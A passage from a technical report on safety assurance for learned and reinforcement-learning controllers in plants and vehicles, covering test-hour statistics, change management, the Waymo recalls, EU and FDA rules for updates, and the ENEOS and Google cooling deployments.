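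| The policy copes with cases it did not train on | Tests by a separate team | The developers never saw these tests | Both teams may have overlooked the same fault |
| The real vessel behaves like the simulated one | Recordings from a supervised trial | The trial included ordinary upsets | The trial took place only in summer |
| The owner will notice if any of this changes | Alarm log, takeover log and checks on the readings | Operators record every takeover | Operators may take over early and hide demands |

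An empty last column would be a bad sign, since it usually means nobody has tried to refute the case. For each row, the assessor can also ask what result would have made the team withdraw the claim.

### Coverage and robustness

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives four criteria for the data. Every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis needs matching data, the data must include the reasonable variations of each scenario, and there must be enough data. The component's results must also stay stable across inputs that a person would treat as the same case. For the vessel, data on a stuck outlet valve would have to include different liquid levels, gas mixtures and amounts of sensor noise.

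In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a detector for 43 types of road sign has to work at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical datasets will have gaps, but developers have to identify the gaps and explain why they are harmless. Overall accuracy can be high despite such gaps. In a dataset behind one model for detecting acute kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were men, so high overall accuracy would reveal little about the model's performance on women.

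Robustness results should be stated in quantities that matter on the plant. A mathematical proof may show that a network gives the same answer if no pixel changes by more than 0.06, but that is little help in predicting how it performs in rain. For the vessel, a useful result would be that the policy still holds the pressure when the sensor is off by 0.2 bar or the valve responds two seconds late.

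AMLAS also requires a separate verification team to find realistic ways to make the model fail. The developers must not see the team's data, because they could train the model to pass those particular cases without removing the underlying weakness.

These methods work better for a component that labels images than for one that controls a plant. A controller's actions change the readings it receives next, so no fixed set of readings can test it fully. This problem is the practical side of Ladkin's objection that TR 5469 does not describe adaptive controllers. He argues that an adaptive controller has to be accurate on every input in its operating range, whereas a component that answers queries has to be accurate only on the queries the system will send it. He also criticises the report for leaving "model" and "algorithm" undefined. In his view, it treats the algorithm much like a software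 library with no safety role of its own, even though a wrong command from an adaptive controller can cause harm directly.

The objection has force, although the report does recommend scenario tests of the whole system, which can include feedback. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, go further and adapt AMLAS to RL. They replace its three datasets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones:

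| Test | Reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | No mission above 20 | At most 10% |
| Developers, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to pass the random tests but failed when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise revising the three plans. An assessor should be stricter about the random tests too. In 1,000 runs, chance can move the success rate by about three percentage points either way, so 60.2% does not establish a true rate of at least 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones also limits each mission, but the test result is an average, and an average of 15.9 is compatible with many missions above 20.

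The verifiers also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle from 5,000 runs and checked it with software. As printed, their formulas swap the codes for hitting the obstacle and reaching the goal, so a vehicle that crashed 60% of the time would pass. The published results fit the intended meaning, which suggests that the error is only in the paper. A real project could make the same error in the check itself, so AMLAS requires a written justification for each translation of a requirement into a formula.

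### Whether to believe the simulator

Most of the evidence for an RL controller comes from a simulator, so engineers also need evidence that the simulator is reliable. The Bureau of Indian Standards text covers whether the simulator suits the purpose, whether its tests can reveal faults, whether its code is correct and how closely its results match reality. Engineers can check the match by running the same scenarios on the simulator and on real equipment. According to the text, simulators poorly reproduce the effect of hardware delays on feedback loops. This matters for a pressure controller, which depends on such a loop.

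On the vessel, engineers can move the outlet valve slightly and compare the real pressure with the simulated one, but they will not cause a dangerous surge to make the same comparison. The simulator is therefore least tested in the conditions that matter most to the safety case, and a policy trained in it may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors there. The York example avoids this problem by assuming that its simulator captures the vehicle perfectly. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

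### How many clean hours are enough

Operating time can support a claim without any knowledge of how the component works. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is

e^(−λt)

To reach 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a component with an unacceptable rate would pass it at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives λt = 3.0, so

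clean hours needed ≈ 3 ÷ target rate

For a function that acts on demand and fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The resulting rule is almost the same, requiring about 3 ÷ p demands without a failure. If one demand fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 ÷ p demands in total, provided that nobody changes the component afterwards.

| To show at least | Clean demands | Clean hours | Years of continuous running |
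|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

If a system handles 300 demands without a failure, that supports a claim that its probability of failure per demand is at most 0.01. Similarly, 300,000 hours without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 100,000 hours. At a chemical plant in Japan, an RL controller operated by ENEOS Materials ran for 840 hours without an operator taking over. This puts an upper bound on the takeover rate of about 0.0036 an hour, or one every 280 hours. Four years of continuous running without a takeover would lower the bound to about 0.00009 an hour, still roughly nine times the highest rate allowed in SIL 1.

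Takeovers are also only a proxy for dangerous failures. An operator may take over because the product is slightly off specification, which endangers no one, or may miss a dangerous situation and leave the controller running.

Claiming a rate of one dangerous demand a year for the vessel requires three years of operation with no dangerous demands. The owner who assumed 0.1 a year, in order to build the shutdown function to SIL 2, would need 30 such years. A six-month trial with no dangerous demands bounds the rate at only six a year, which would require a SIL 4 shutdown function given the same alarm and tolerable accident rate. A trial of realistic length therefore cannot support the claim alone, so the owner also has to rely on the simulator and the other arguments.

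### What the hours assume

Hours without surges are weak evidence of how a policy handles surges. If the vessel has two surges a year, three years include only six, and handling all six correctly rules out only policies that mishandle about 40% or more of surges. A policy that mishandled 40% would cause 0.8 demands a year and meet the target. If a new well then brought a surge every week, the same policy could cause about 20 demands a year, so the top claim has to name the wells.

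Engineers can simulate surges as often as they like. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends including extra examples of rare events with severe consequences. Engineers who do this must weight the results by how often each event occurs in service, or the failure rate in the test will not match the plant's.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined how far testing can establish the reliability of aircraft software. A system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights has an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They found that testing faster than real time helps if a system receives inputs rarely. This is true of a shutdown function needed once a year, but not of a flight controller that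 reads its sensors ten times a second. If each demand on the shutdown function takes under a minute to simulate, engineers can test 300 in an afternoon.

Computers have since become much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. They argue that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment, and whatever judges each result, can be trusted. If a simulator's pass criterion checks only the highest pressure, for example, a million passing runs may include thousands in which the policy emptied the vessel. They also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, arguing that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner can afford.

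*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4. According to the standard's own catalogue of techniques, however, very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

### What prior belief can add

Assessors usually know who built the component and how, and Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how much this helps. An observer with no prior view who sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failure. That observer's 95% bound on the failure rate is again 3 ÷ t. An observer who believes in a typical life of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must essentially have believed in it beforehand.

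The prior belief therefore needs its own justification, and following a standard provides less of it than one might expect. Two decades later, the same two researchers called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what compliance at a given SIL implies about a system's actual reliability.

A better basis may be the probability that a program has no faults at all. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) says that software assurance consists largely of examining requirements, specifications and other documents. This work can provide confidence that no faults remain. Nobody expects it to find faults in safety-critical software, and finding some would cast serious doubt on how the developers had worked. If an assessor is 99% sure that a ten-line shutdown program is perfect, testing has to cover only the remaining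 1% of doubt.

This argument is of little use for a large neural network, because the network's acceptance criteria usually allow errors and nobody can seriously believe that it has none. The argument works much better for a supervisor simple enough to read, which is another reason to base the safety claim on the supervisor.

The usual formulas also treat each hour or demand as an independent trial, although a controller's successive readings are closely related. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that Bayesian assessment does not need this assumption. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, says that quantifying reliability won't suit every program, but that leaving it out where it is suitable may mean missing a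 chance to reduce risk.

### Records from other plants and from robotaxis

IEC 61511 lets an owner support the choice of a device with its record in similar service, which engineers call prior use. A pressure sensor that has lasted for years in wet gas will probably last in the next wet-gas plant. Software is harder to compare, because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another. Ten vessels running the same fixed policy could accumulate three years of failure-free operation in under four months, but the total counts as evidence only if their gas, valves and operators are much alike.

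Robotaxi fleets can accumulate experience far faster than a plant. But American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well. Companies such as Waymo therefore also compare more frequent events, such as crashes with injuries. If human drivers had one of these per million miles, an equally safe fleet would have about 50 in 50 million miles, and a count of 20 would be very unlikely to be due to luck.

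Such a result is strong evidence that the fleet had fewer injury crashes on the roads it used. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because the rare crashes that kill may have different causes. It also may not hold on motorways or in a city with snow. The human crash rate used for comparison must come from similar roads and allow for the minor crashes that drivers never report. Over that many miles, a company will also have updated its software repeatedly, so only part of the record comes from the current version.

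Less serious incidents can still give a warning long before a fleet has driven enough miles for a reliable estimate of its death rate. Ladkin writes that Uber's 40 experimental vehicles had 37 incidents, many of them collisions, in the 18 months before one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018.

### Evidence after start-up

Since there is little early evidence, the safety case has to be extended with evidence gathered in service. Hawkins and colleagues require the system to check its key assumptions while it runs and to record erroneous outputs. For RL, Imrie and colleagues want this log to keep the sequence of events, because the cause of a bad outcome may occur many steps before anyone sees the result. On the vessel, a log entry recording that the pressure reached the alarm limit is much less useful than a record of the valve movements in the ten minutes before it.

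The monitors also determine which hours count. If the gas becomes wetter than the top claim allows, the owner should hand control back to the conventional controller. Any hours the policy runs in wetter gas before that handover provide little evidence about the claim, even if nothing goes wrong.

### Why every change costs evidence

The 3 in the formula is valid only for one component with one failure rate. Once its parameters change, the earlier test hours are evidence about a different component. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about repairs to ordinary software, where a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure.

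More frequent updates leave fewer test hours for each version, which weakens the bound on its failure rate. If only the current version's hours count, a policy that the owner replaces every month accumulates at most about 730 hours, enough to bound its failure rate at one failure in 240 hours. A policy that updates itself every night accumulates at most 24 hours, which gives a bound of one failure in eight hours. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure probability varies over time needs more testing than one with a constant probability.

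Online updates may not make a component more reliable. Engineers have models that predict a program's reliability from the failures found and repaired so far, but the gains slow down. Littlewood and Strigini report that in one command and control system, increasing the average time to the next failure less than fourfold took almost twelve times as much testing in total. The predictions also generally depend on the assumption that repairs work, whereas an online update need not correct any known fault. Ladkin adds that some networks make different decisions if they receive the same training data in a different order, so even retraining on unchanged data may produce a component with new weaknesses.

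The defender could instead count the learning process as the component and each update as one trial of it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes and no failures, an observer with no prior view should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After a year of good nightly updates, the chance that the next one is bad is 1 in 367, or about one expected bad update in the following year. Even this estimate assumes that someone can tell each morning whether the night's update was good.

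To reuse more of the earlier evidence, the owner has to show what the update left unchanged. If engineers refit one constant in a pressure formula, they can calculate its effect over the whole operating range. Showing what stayed the same is harder when they retrain a network and every parameter changes.

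## Changing a component after approval

Plant engineers routinely replace sensors, move trip points and correct software in approved systems, and the standards don't make them restart the approval process each time. They first carry out an impact analysis, which identifies what a proposed change could affect, and use it to determine how much approval work they must repeat. A learned component can improve in the same way, through a series of versions that are each examined before entering service. Newer rules for AI systems and medical devices also let developers have some future changes examined in advance.

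### The modification procedure

Suppose a new well starts to send wetter gas to the pressure vessel, and the owner wants to retrain the policy. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 have much the same procedure for changing a safety system, and the owner could apply it here:

1. An engineer writes a request that describes the change, the reason for it and the hazards it may affect.
2. A competent person or team carries out the impact analysis and writes a report. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* (SIS stands for safety instrumented system) advises that another competent and independent person review and approve it.
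3. A manager authorises the work or refuses it. Nobody may start before this.
4. If the change could affect safety, the team returns to the earliest lifecycle phase it touches and repeats the work from there.
5. Engineers verify the changed parts and check that everything else still works.
6. The owner records the change, the analysis, the approvals and the test results.

The gas is wetter than the hazard study assumed, so at step 4 the team has to go a long way back and reopen that study before training anything. If the owner only wanted to add more data from the existing wells, the team could probably start again at the data requirements.

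The amount of testing at step 5 depends on the SIL. Engineers always retest the software module they changed. At higher levels they also retest the modules it affects, and either validate the whole system again or run regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. Engineers can save effort by not retesting unaffected modules when a program has separate ones for reading the sensor and for deciding when to trip, but they can't exempt part of a retrained network this way because it isn't divided into separate modules.

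Step 6 needs additions too. An assessment template from the 61508 Association (2023) lists what a team must keep under version control, including specifications, source code, test results and all the tools used to build or test the software. For a learned component, the list should also include the training data and labels, the reward function, the trained parameters and the random seed. Without them, nobody can reproduce the old version or work out why the new one behaves differently.

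The vessel's policy belongs to the basic process control system, so the IEC 61511 procedure for safety systems doesn't automatically cover it. It should instead be covered by management of change, the plant's general process for reviewing alterations. In the United States, the federal process safety rule has required this process at hazardous chemical sites since 1992. The rule exempts only a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for one of the same specification. A retrained policy is not a replacement in kind, even if it runs on the same computer and its file is the same size.

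### A retrained policy that gets better and worse

The engineers add wet-gas data, retrain the policy and run both versions through the same 1,000 simulated scenarios. A run fails if the pressure would pass its limit unless another safeguard acted. The results, invented for illustration, are:

| Scenario | Expected times a year | Test runs | Old version fails | New version fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
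| Burst of wet gas | 4 | 600 | 60 (10%) | 6 (1%) |
| Surge in dry gas | 2 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 6 (2%) |
| Outlet valve slow to respond | 2 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 30 (30%) |

The pass rate rises from 92.9% to 95.8%, and the wet-gas problem almost disappears. But the new version fails six times as often as the old one when the valve is slow. A burst of wet gas often causes a brief rise in pressure that ends by itself, so the policy has learned to wait before opening the valve further. When the valve is slow, that delay leaves too little time to open it.

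Multiplying each failure rate by the yearly frequency gives 0.54 dangerous demands a year for the old version and 0.68 for the new version. The safety case allows up to one a year, so a reviewer who checked only the pass rate and the demand rate would approve the update.

The reviewer would be wrong, because the new demands are more dangerous. Suppose the operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten in the first two scenarios, but to half of them when the valve is slow and the pressure rises faster. The shutdown function, which is designed for up to 0.1 demands a year, would then face 0.094 under the old version and 0.308 under the new one. If the shutdown function fails on 0.02% of demands, the accident rate rises from one in about 53,000 years to one in about 16,000, which exceeds the owner's limit of one in 50,000.

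The engineers would see the problem if they compared the two versions scenario by scenario, with a separate limit for each scenario. They would also see it if they listed every run that the old version passed and the new one failed, because the list would include at least 25 runs with a slow valve. Such a list can also show changes that don't appear in the totals. For example, both versions failed six surge runs, but they may not be the same six. To see why the failures matter more, the engineers would also have to measure how much time the operator has between the alarm and the pressure limit.

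The suite needs enough runs of the rare scenario. With only ten slow-valve runs and one failure allowed, the new version would still pass about 15% of the time. An engineer who thought of this as a wet-gas update might also have left out the slow-valve runs entirely. That could be reasonable for conventional software if the change didn't touch the code that handles the valve, but the team should run the full suite every time it retrains a network.

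The team can now add slow-valve data, retrain and repeat all the tests. Or it can keep the old policy and have the conventional controller take over in wet gas, which gives up some performance but needs much less new evidence.

### Vehicle software updates

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates to type-approved vehicles. An approval authority first audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must determine and record whether it affects a type-approved system or anything else the vehicle needs to run safely. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. An identification number links the software in the vehicle to the approval, so inspectors can check which version is installed. If an installation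 fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or go into a safe state.

This is an impact analysis backed by a regulator, but the manufacturer carries it out, so an update it wrongly considers irrelevant to the approval may never reach the authority. The regulation also has no tests specific to retrained networks, though ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on re-approving them.

The United States has no type approval for cars, so a company can release an update without prior approval, but it must report a recall if it finds a safety defect. Waymo, which owns its robotaxis, usually carries out a recall by updating their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a real case of the regression problem. Waymo's cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In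 August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

The older feature had not changed, but its input had. An impact analysis for the new release would have had to identify every feature that used the predictions and retest each one.

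Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September 2025. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such cases found the cause, and the company rolled out a correction between 5 and 17 November. It did not decide to call this a recall until 2 December. No collisions occurred, but Waymo knew of 12 citations, the last on 14 November. A gradual rollout limits the damage if the correction is faulty, but it leaves some vehicles with the old fault for longer.

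In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

Something similar happened on freeways. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars entered construction zones at least 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In some cases the software had not recognised the zone or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo kept the cars off freeways, changed the software and began to return them on 25 June. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. It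 recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles but had no software remedy ready by the end of November. None of these incidents involved a collision or injury.

Waymo resolved the second recall that month more quickly. One of its cars had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, then collided after something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

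Taking the cars off freeways is the fleet's closest equivalent to closing the inlet valve. It needs little new evidence, because the cars keep doing only what they did before. Returning them to freeways is harder to justify. Eleven incidents in 40 days is an average of one every 3.6 days. By the rule of three from the test-hour calculations, about 11 days without an incident, with the same amount of freeway driving and roadworks, would show with 95% confidence that a new correction had reduced the rate at all. Showing a tenfold reduction would take about 109 incident-free days, with no further update to the relevant software during that period.

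### European rules for components that keep learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has specific rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The warehouse robot that stops when something comes too close would have such a component if its person detector kept learning. Most machinery manufacturers simply sign a declaration of conformity, but this robot's manufacturer would also need an assessment by an independent notified body.

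The regulation allows learning in service, but the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the behaviour is intended to evolve after sale. The manufacturer must set limits for the safety functions. Neither the machine nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for one year, and a log of safety software versions, which is kept for five years.

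The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only components that change in service. A broader reading would also include a trained network that the manufacturer froze before sale. A manufacturer with a frozen network should settle early with a notified body which reading applies, because that determines whether the outside assessment is compulsory.

The AI Act deals with continued learning more directly. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4) of the 2024 text, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider set them in advance and described them in the technical documentation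 for the first assessment.

It is unclear how precisely the provider has to specify them. A statement that the system will improve with experience gives an assessor nothing to check. A better description would name the parameters that may change, their permitted range, the worst acceptable result in each scenario and what happens if the system does worse. A pressure formula whose three constants are refitted within fixed ranges could be described this way, but few large networks that learn freely could.

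Article 15 also requires providers to address bias from feedback loops, where a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, a controller that keeps a vessel's pressure steady collects data mostly from steady conditions, which biases what it learns.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them and changed how they apply to machines:

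| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as safety components in gas, water and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, and the latest date for equivalent requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

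For machinery, the European Commission must now write the AI Act's technical requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, expects this to spare manufacturers a second conformity assessment (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The articles to be carried over include the one on feedback loops but not Article 43, which contains the allowance for predetermined changes, so that allowance won't transfer automatically. The Machinery Regulation may make up for this, because its definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

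The 2026 amendment also narrows what counts as a safety function. According to its preamble, AI intended solely to optimise performance does not have one. That seems to exclude the vessel's throughput optimiser, but the definition of a safety component still includes anything whose failure endangers people. An optimiser at usage level C can cause more demands on the shutdown function, so it could meet that definition, and its owner should not assume it is exempt.

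A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date has to comply with the new rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. An owner may therefore put off useful retraining because it could bring the whole system under the rules. Compliance would also be difficult at present because few of the supporting standards are finished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

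### The medical-device model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed method for approving changes in advance. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device has to apply again. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI software, first finalized in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts.

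The first is a description of the planned modifications. For example, a manufacturer of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for a new make of scanner. The second is the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the updated model must achieve. The third is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, explains how the protocol controls the risks and considers how the modifications affect one another.

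The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA recommends a small number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test, so a general plan to improve the software would not be enough. Updates may be automatic and may differ between hospitals. If a retrained version misses the required results, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules.

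These plans were in use before the guidance. The FDA's 2021 action plan for AI software cites one for a program that guides users through a heart ultrasound, which the agency had authorised in February 2020. Plans are still uncommon, and most of the more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices the FDA had listed by early 2025 have none. The number of approved plans also gives little idea of how well they work, because the FDA approves a plan before the manufacturer makes any of the updates. Comparing devices' performance before and after several updates would be a better test.

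A plan for the vessel's policy could allow retraining when the gas composition changes within a stated range and the sensors and valve stay the same. Its protocol could limit failures to 10% in each scenario and demands on the shutdown function to 0.1 per year. The retrained version above would have exceeded both limits, so the old policy would have stayed in service.

Even with good limits, two weaknesses would remain. First, a team that tries enough unacceptable versions may get one through the tests by luck. If each has a 5% chance of passing, 12 attempts give a 46% chance that at least one passes. The protocol should therefore require the team to record failed attempts and use fresh test cases. Second, performance could decline gradually. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, 12 monthly updates could raise the slow-valve failure rate from 5% to 17%. Comparing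 each version with the one originally approved prevents this.

### Who examines the next version

The available arrangements differ mainly in how much of the examination takes place before anyone knows what the new version will do:

| Option | What someone must examine again | Who decides on new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing in the component, but the plant around it may change | Nobody, until someone requests a change |
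| Periodically retrained | The whole learned component, and whatever depends on it | The owner or manufacturer after an impact analysis, with an assessor or authority where the rules require one |
| Changing within pre-approved bounds | Each version against the agreed tests, or the limits that contain it | The assessor or regulator sets the bounds, and the developer or an automatic check applies them |
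| Freely learning | Everything, after every update | In practice, the learning algorithm |

The third option combines two arrangements. Under an FDA plan, the regulator approves a procedure, and each version has to pass its tests before release. For the optimiser that proposes a target pressure within a narrow band, the assessor approves a limit on the output, and versions that stay within it need no tests of their own. The second arrangement allows much faster learning, but only where a fixed limit can contain the danger. No such limit exists for a person detector, so its developer has to test each version before release.

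Periodic retraining suits most plants because their conditions change over months, which gives engineers time to repeat the tests. Preparing a plan in advance is worthwhile when the owner expects many similar changes, such as when ten vessels will each receive gas from new wells. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 have no formal equivalent of the FDA's plan, so the owner would have to agree on one with the assessor and still carry out an impact analysis for each update. The plan would shorten that analysis because the tests and limits would already be settled.

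## Deploying reinforcement learning in industrial plants

Since 2022, a controller trained by reinforcement learning (RL) has operated two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber. Yokogawa, which makes control systems, supplied the controller. Almost everything published about the project comes from these two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the fullest account of the procedure, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

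### A task that nobody had automated

The valves serve a distillation column that separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Waste heat and steam both warm the column, so using more waste heat saves steam. The liquid in the column must also stay near a set level, or the product's quality suffers, and a sudden rain shower can upset the balance. Engineers had tried to automate the valves with the plant's main control system and with advanced process control, in which a mathematical model sets the targets for simpler control loops. Neither worked, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

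Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that his team had not wanted to replace controllers that already worked well. They looked for a task that still needed frequent manual work and had a clear goal, useful data and a worthwhile effect on quality or energy use. The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR, and went through four stages:

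1. Engineers built a simulator of the column from design information and plant data. The algorithm learned its policy there and did not experiment on the real column.
2. They checked how the policy would have behaved on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months the policy only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
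4. The team connected the policy to the valves, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off at any time.

Yokogawa (2022) adds that the team used live data to check whether the policy was stable, whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. The third stage did not test the recommendations that operators refused, because these were never applied to the column. Anyone who copies the procedure should record each refusal and the reason for it, because the closed-loop policy will later take those actions without operator approval.

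Sakura's summary was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". A plant owner should not take this to mean that the model counts as protection against accidents it starts itself.

### 35 days, then four years

The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. During the run, nobody took over control and the column made no off-spec product. Operators working by hand would have made more than 3,000 rounds of adjustments.

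In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times during the 840-hour run to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Although nobody took over, the calls suggest that some operators wanted to. In any case, 840 hours would support only a weak claim about safety.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued through a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and Sakura had attributed no problems to the model.

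The policy's long success could weaken the fallback. If the policy fails, the plant returns to ordinary operation, in which operators adjust these valves by hand. People who once did this every 15 minutes may have hardly done it for years, so the plant needs to keep them in practice.

### What the steam saving means

Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote gives the baseline as the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. The 40% therefore applies to one use of steam on one column, not to the whole plant.

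The saving also comes from a before-and-after comparison by the companies that developed and bought the system. It combines the benefit of automating a manual job with any benefit specific to RL. Because earlier attempts at automation had failed, there was no working conventional controller to compare the RL system with. A plant that already controls a similar column automatically should expect a smaller saving.

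### Whether the policy learns in service

Everything the companies have published about the procedure points to offline learning with periodic replacement, although neither company states outright that the policy stays fixed between versions. The algorithm learned in the simulator, and Yokogawa put a new version with "even higher stability" into service in April 2022, after the shutdown. Staff later said they were building another model and could return to the current one if it didn't work. Yokogawa calls the system a "self-learning AI control model", but its list of steps places the self-learning in the simulator.

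The change history is less clear. One benefit listed in the 2023 announcement is that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. That is consistent with the April 2022 replacement only if the two statements refer to different shutdowns or "the same model" includes a revised version. An assessor would need the version log to know how many of the four years count as evidence for the policy now in service.

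### Google's cooling controllers

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a controller that did keep learning in service. They worked with Trane, which provided the building management system. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a university and at a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, the controller ran the chiller plant, which cools water for the air conditioning.

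Every five minutes, the controller reads 50 measurements and generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Ten neural networks then predict each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 quantities that have to stay within limits. The networks differ slightly, so the spread of their predictions indicates how uncertain they are. If μ is the average prediction for a limited quantity, σ the spread and u the upper limit, the controller keeps a combination only if

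μ + σ ≤ u

From the remaining combinations, the system usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases, or about 14 times a day, it explores, counting uncertainty in a combination's favour. It retrains the networks daily on all the data so far, so each night's model differs from the last.

The filter resembles a supervisor but relies on the same learned networks as the controller. Luo and colleagues could guarantee only that the system met the 59 constraints on the settings themselves, which a program can check directly. Meeting the 24 limits on measured quantities depended on the predictions being right. The building management system, which was outside the learned part, ran its own safety checks. It took back control if a violation went too far or no permitted settings remained, and a person then had to switch the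 AI on again.

This is online learning, which ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows only at usage level D. It was suitable for the cooling system because small violations were acceptable and a bad decision would mostly make the building uncomfortable. ENEOS could not take the same risks with a column full of flammable hydrocarbons.

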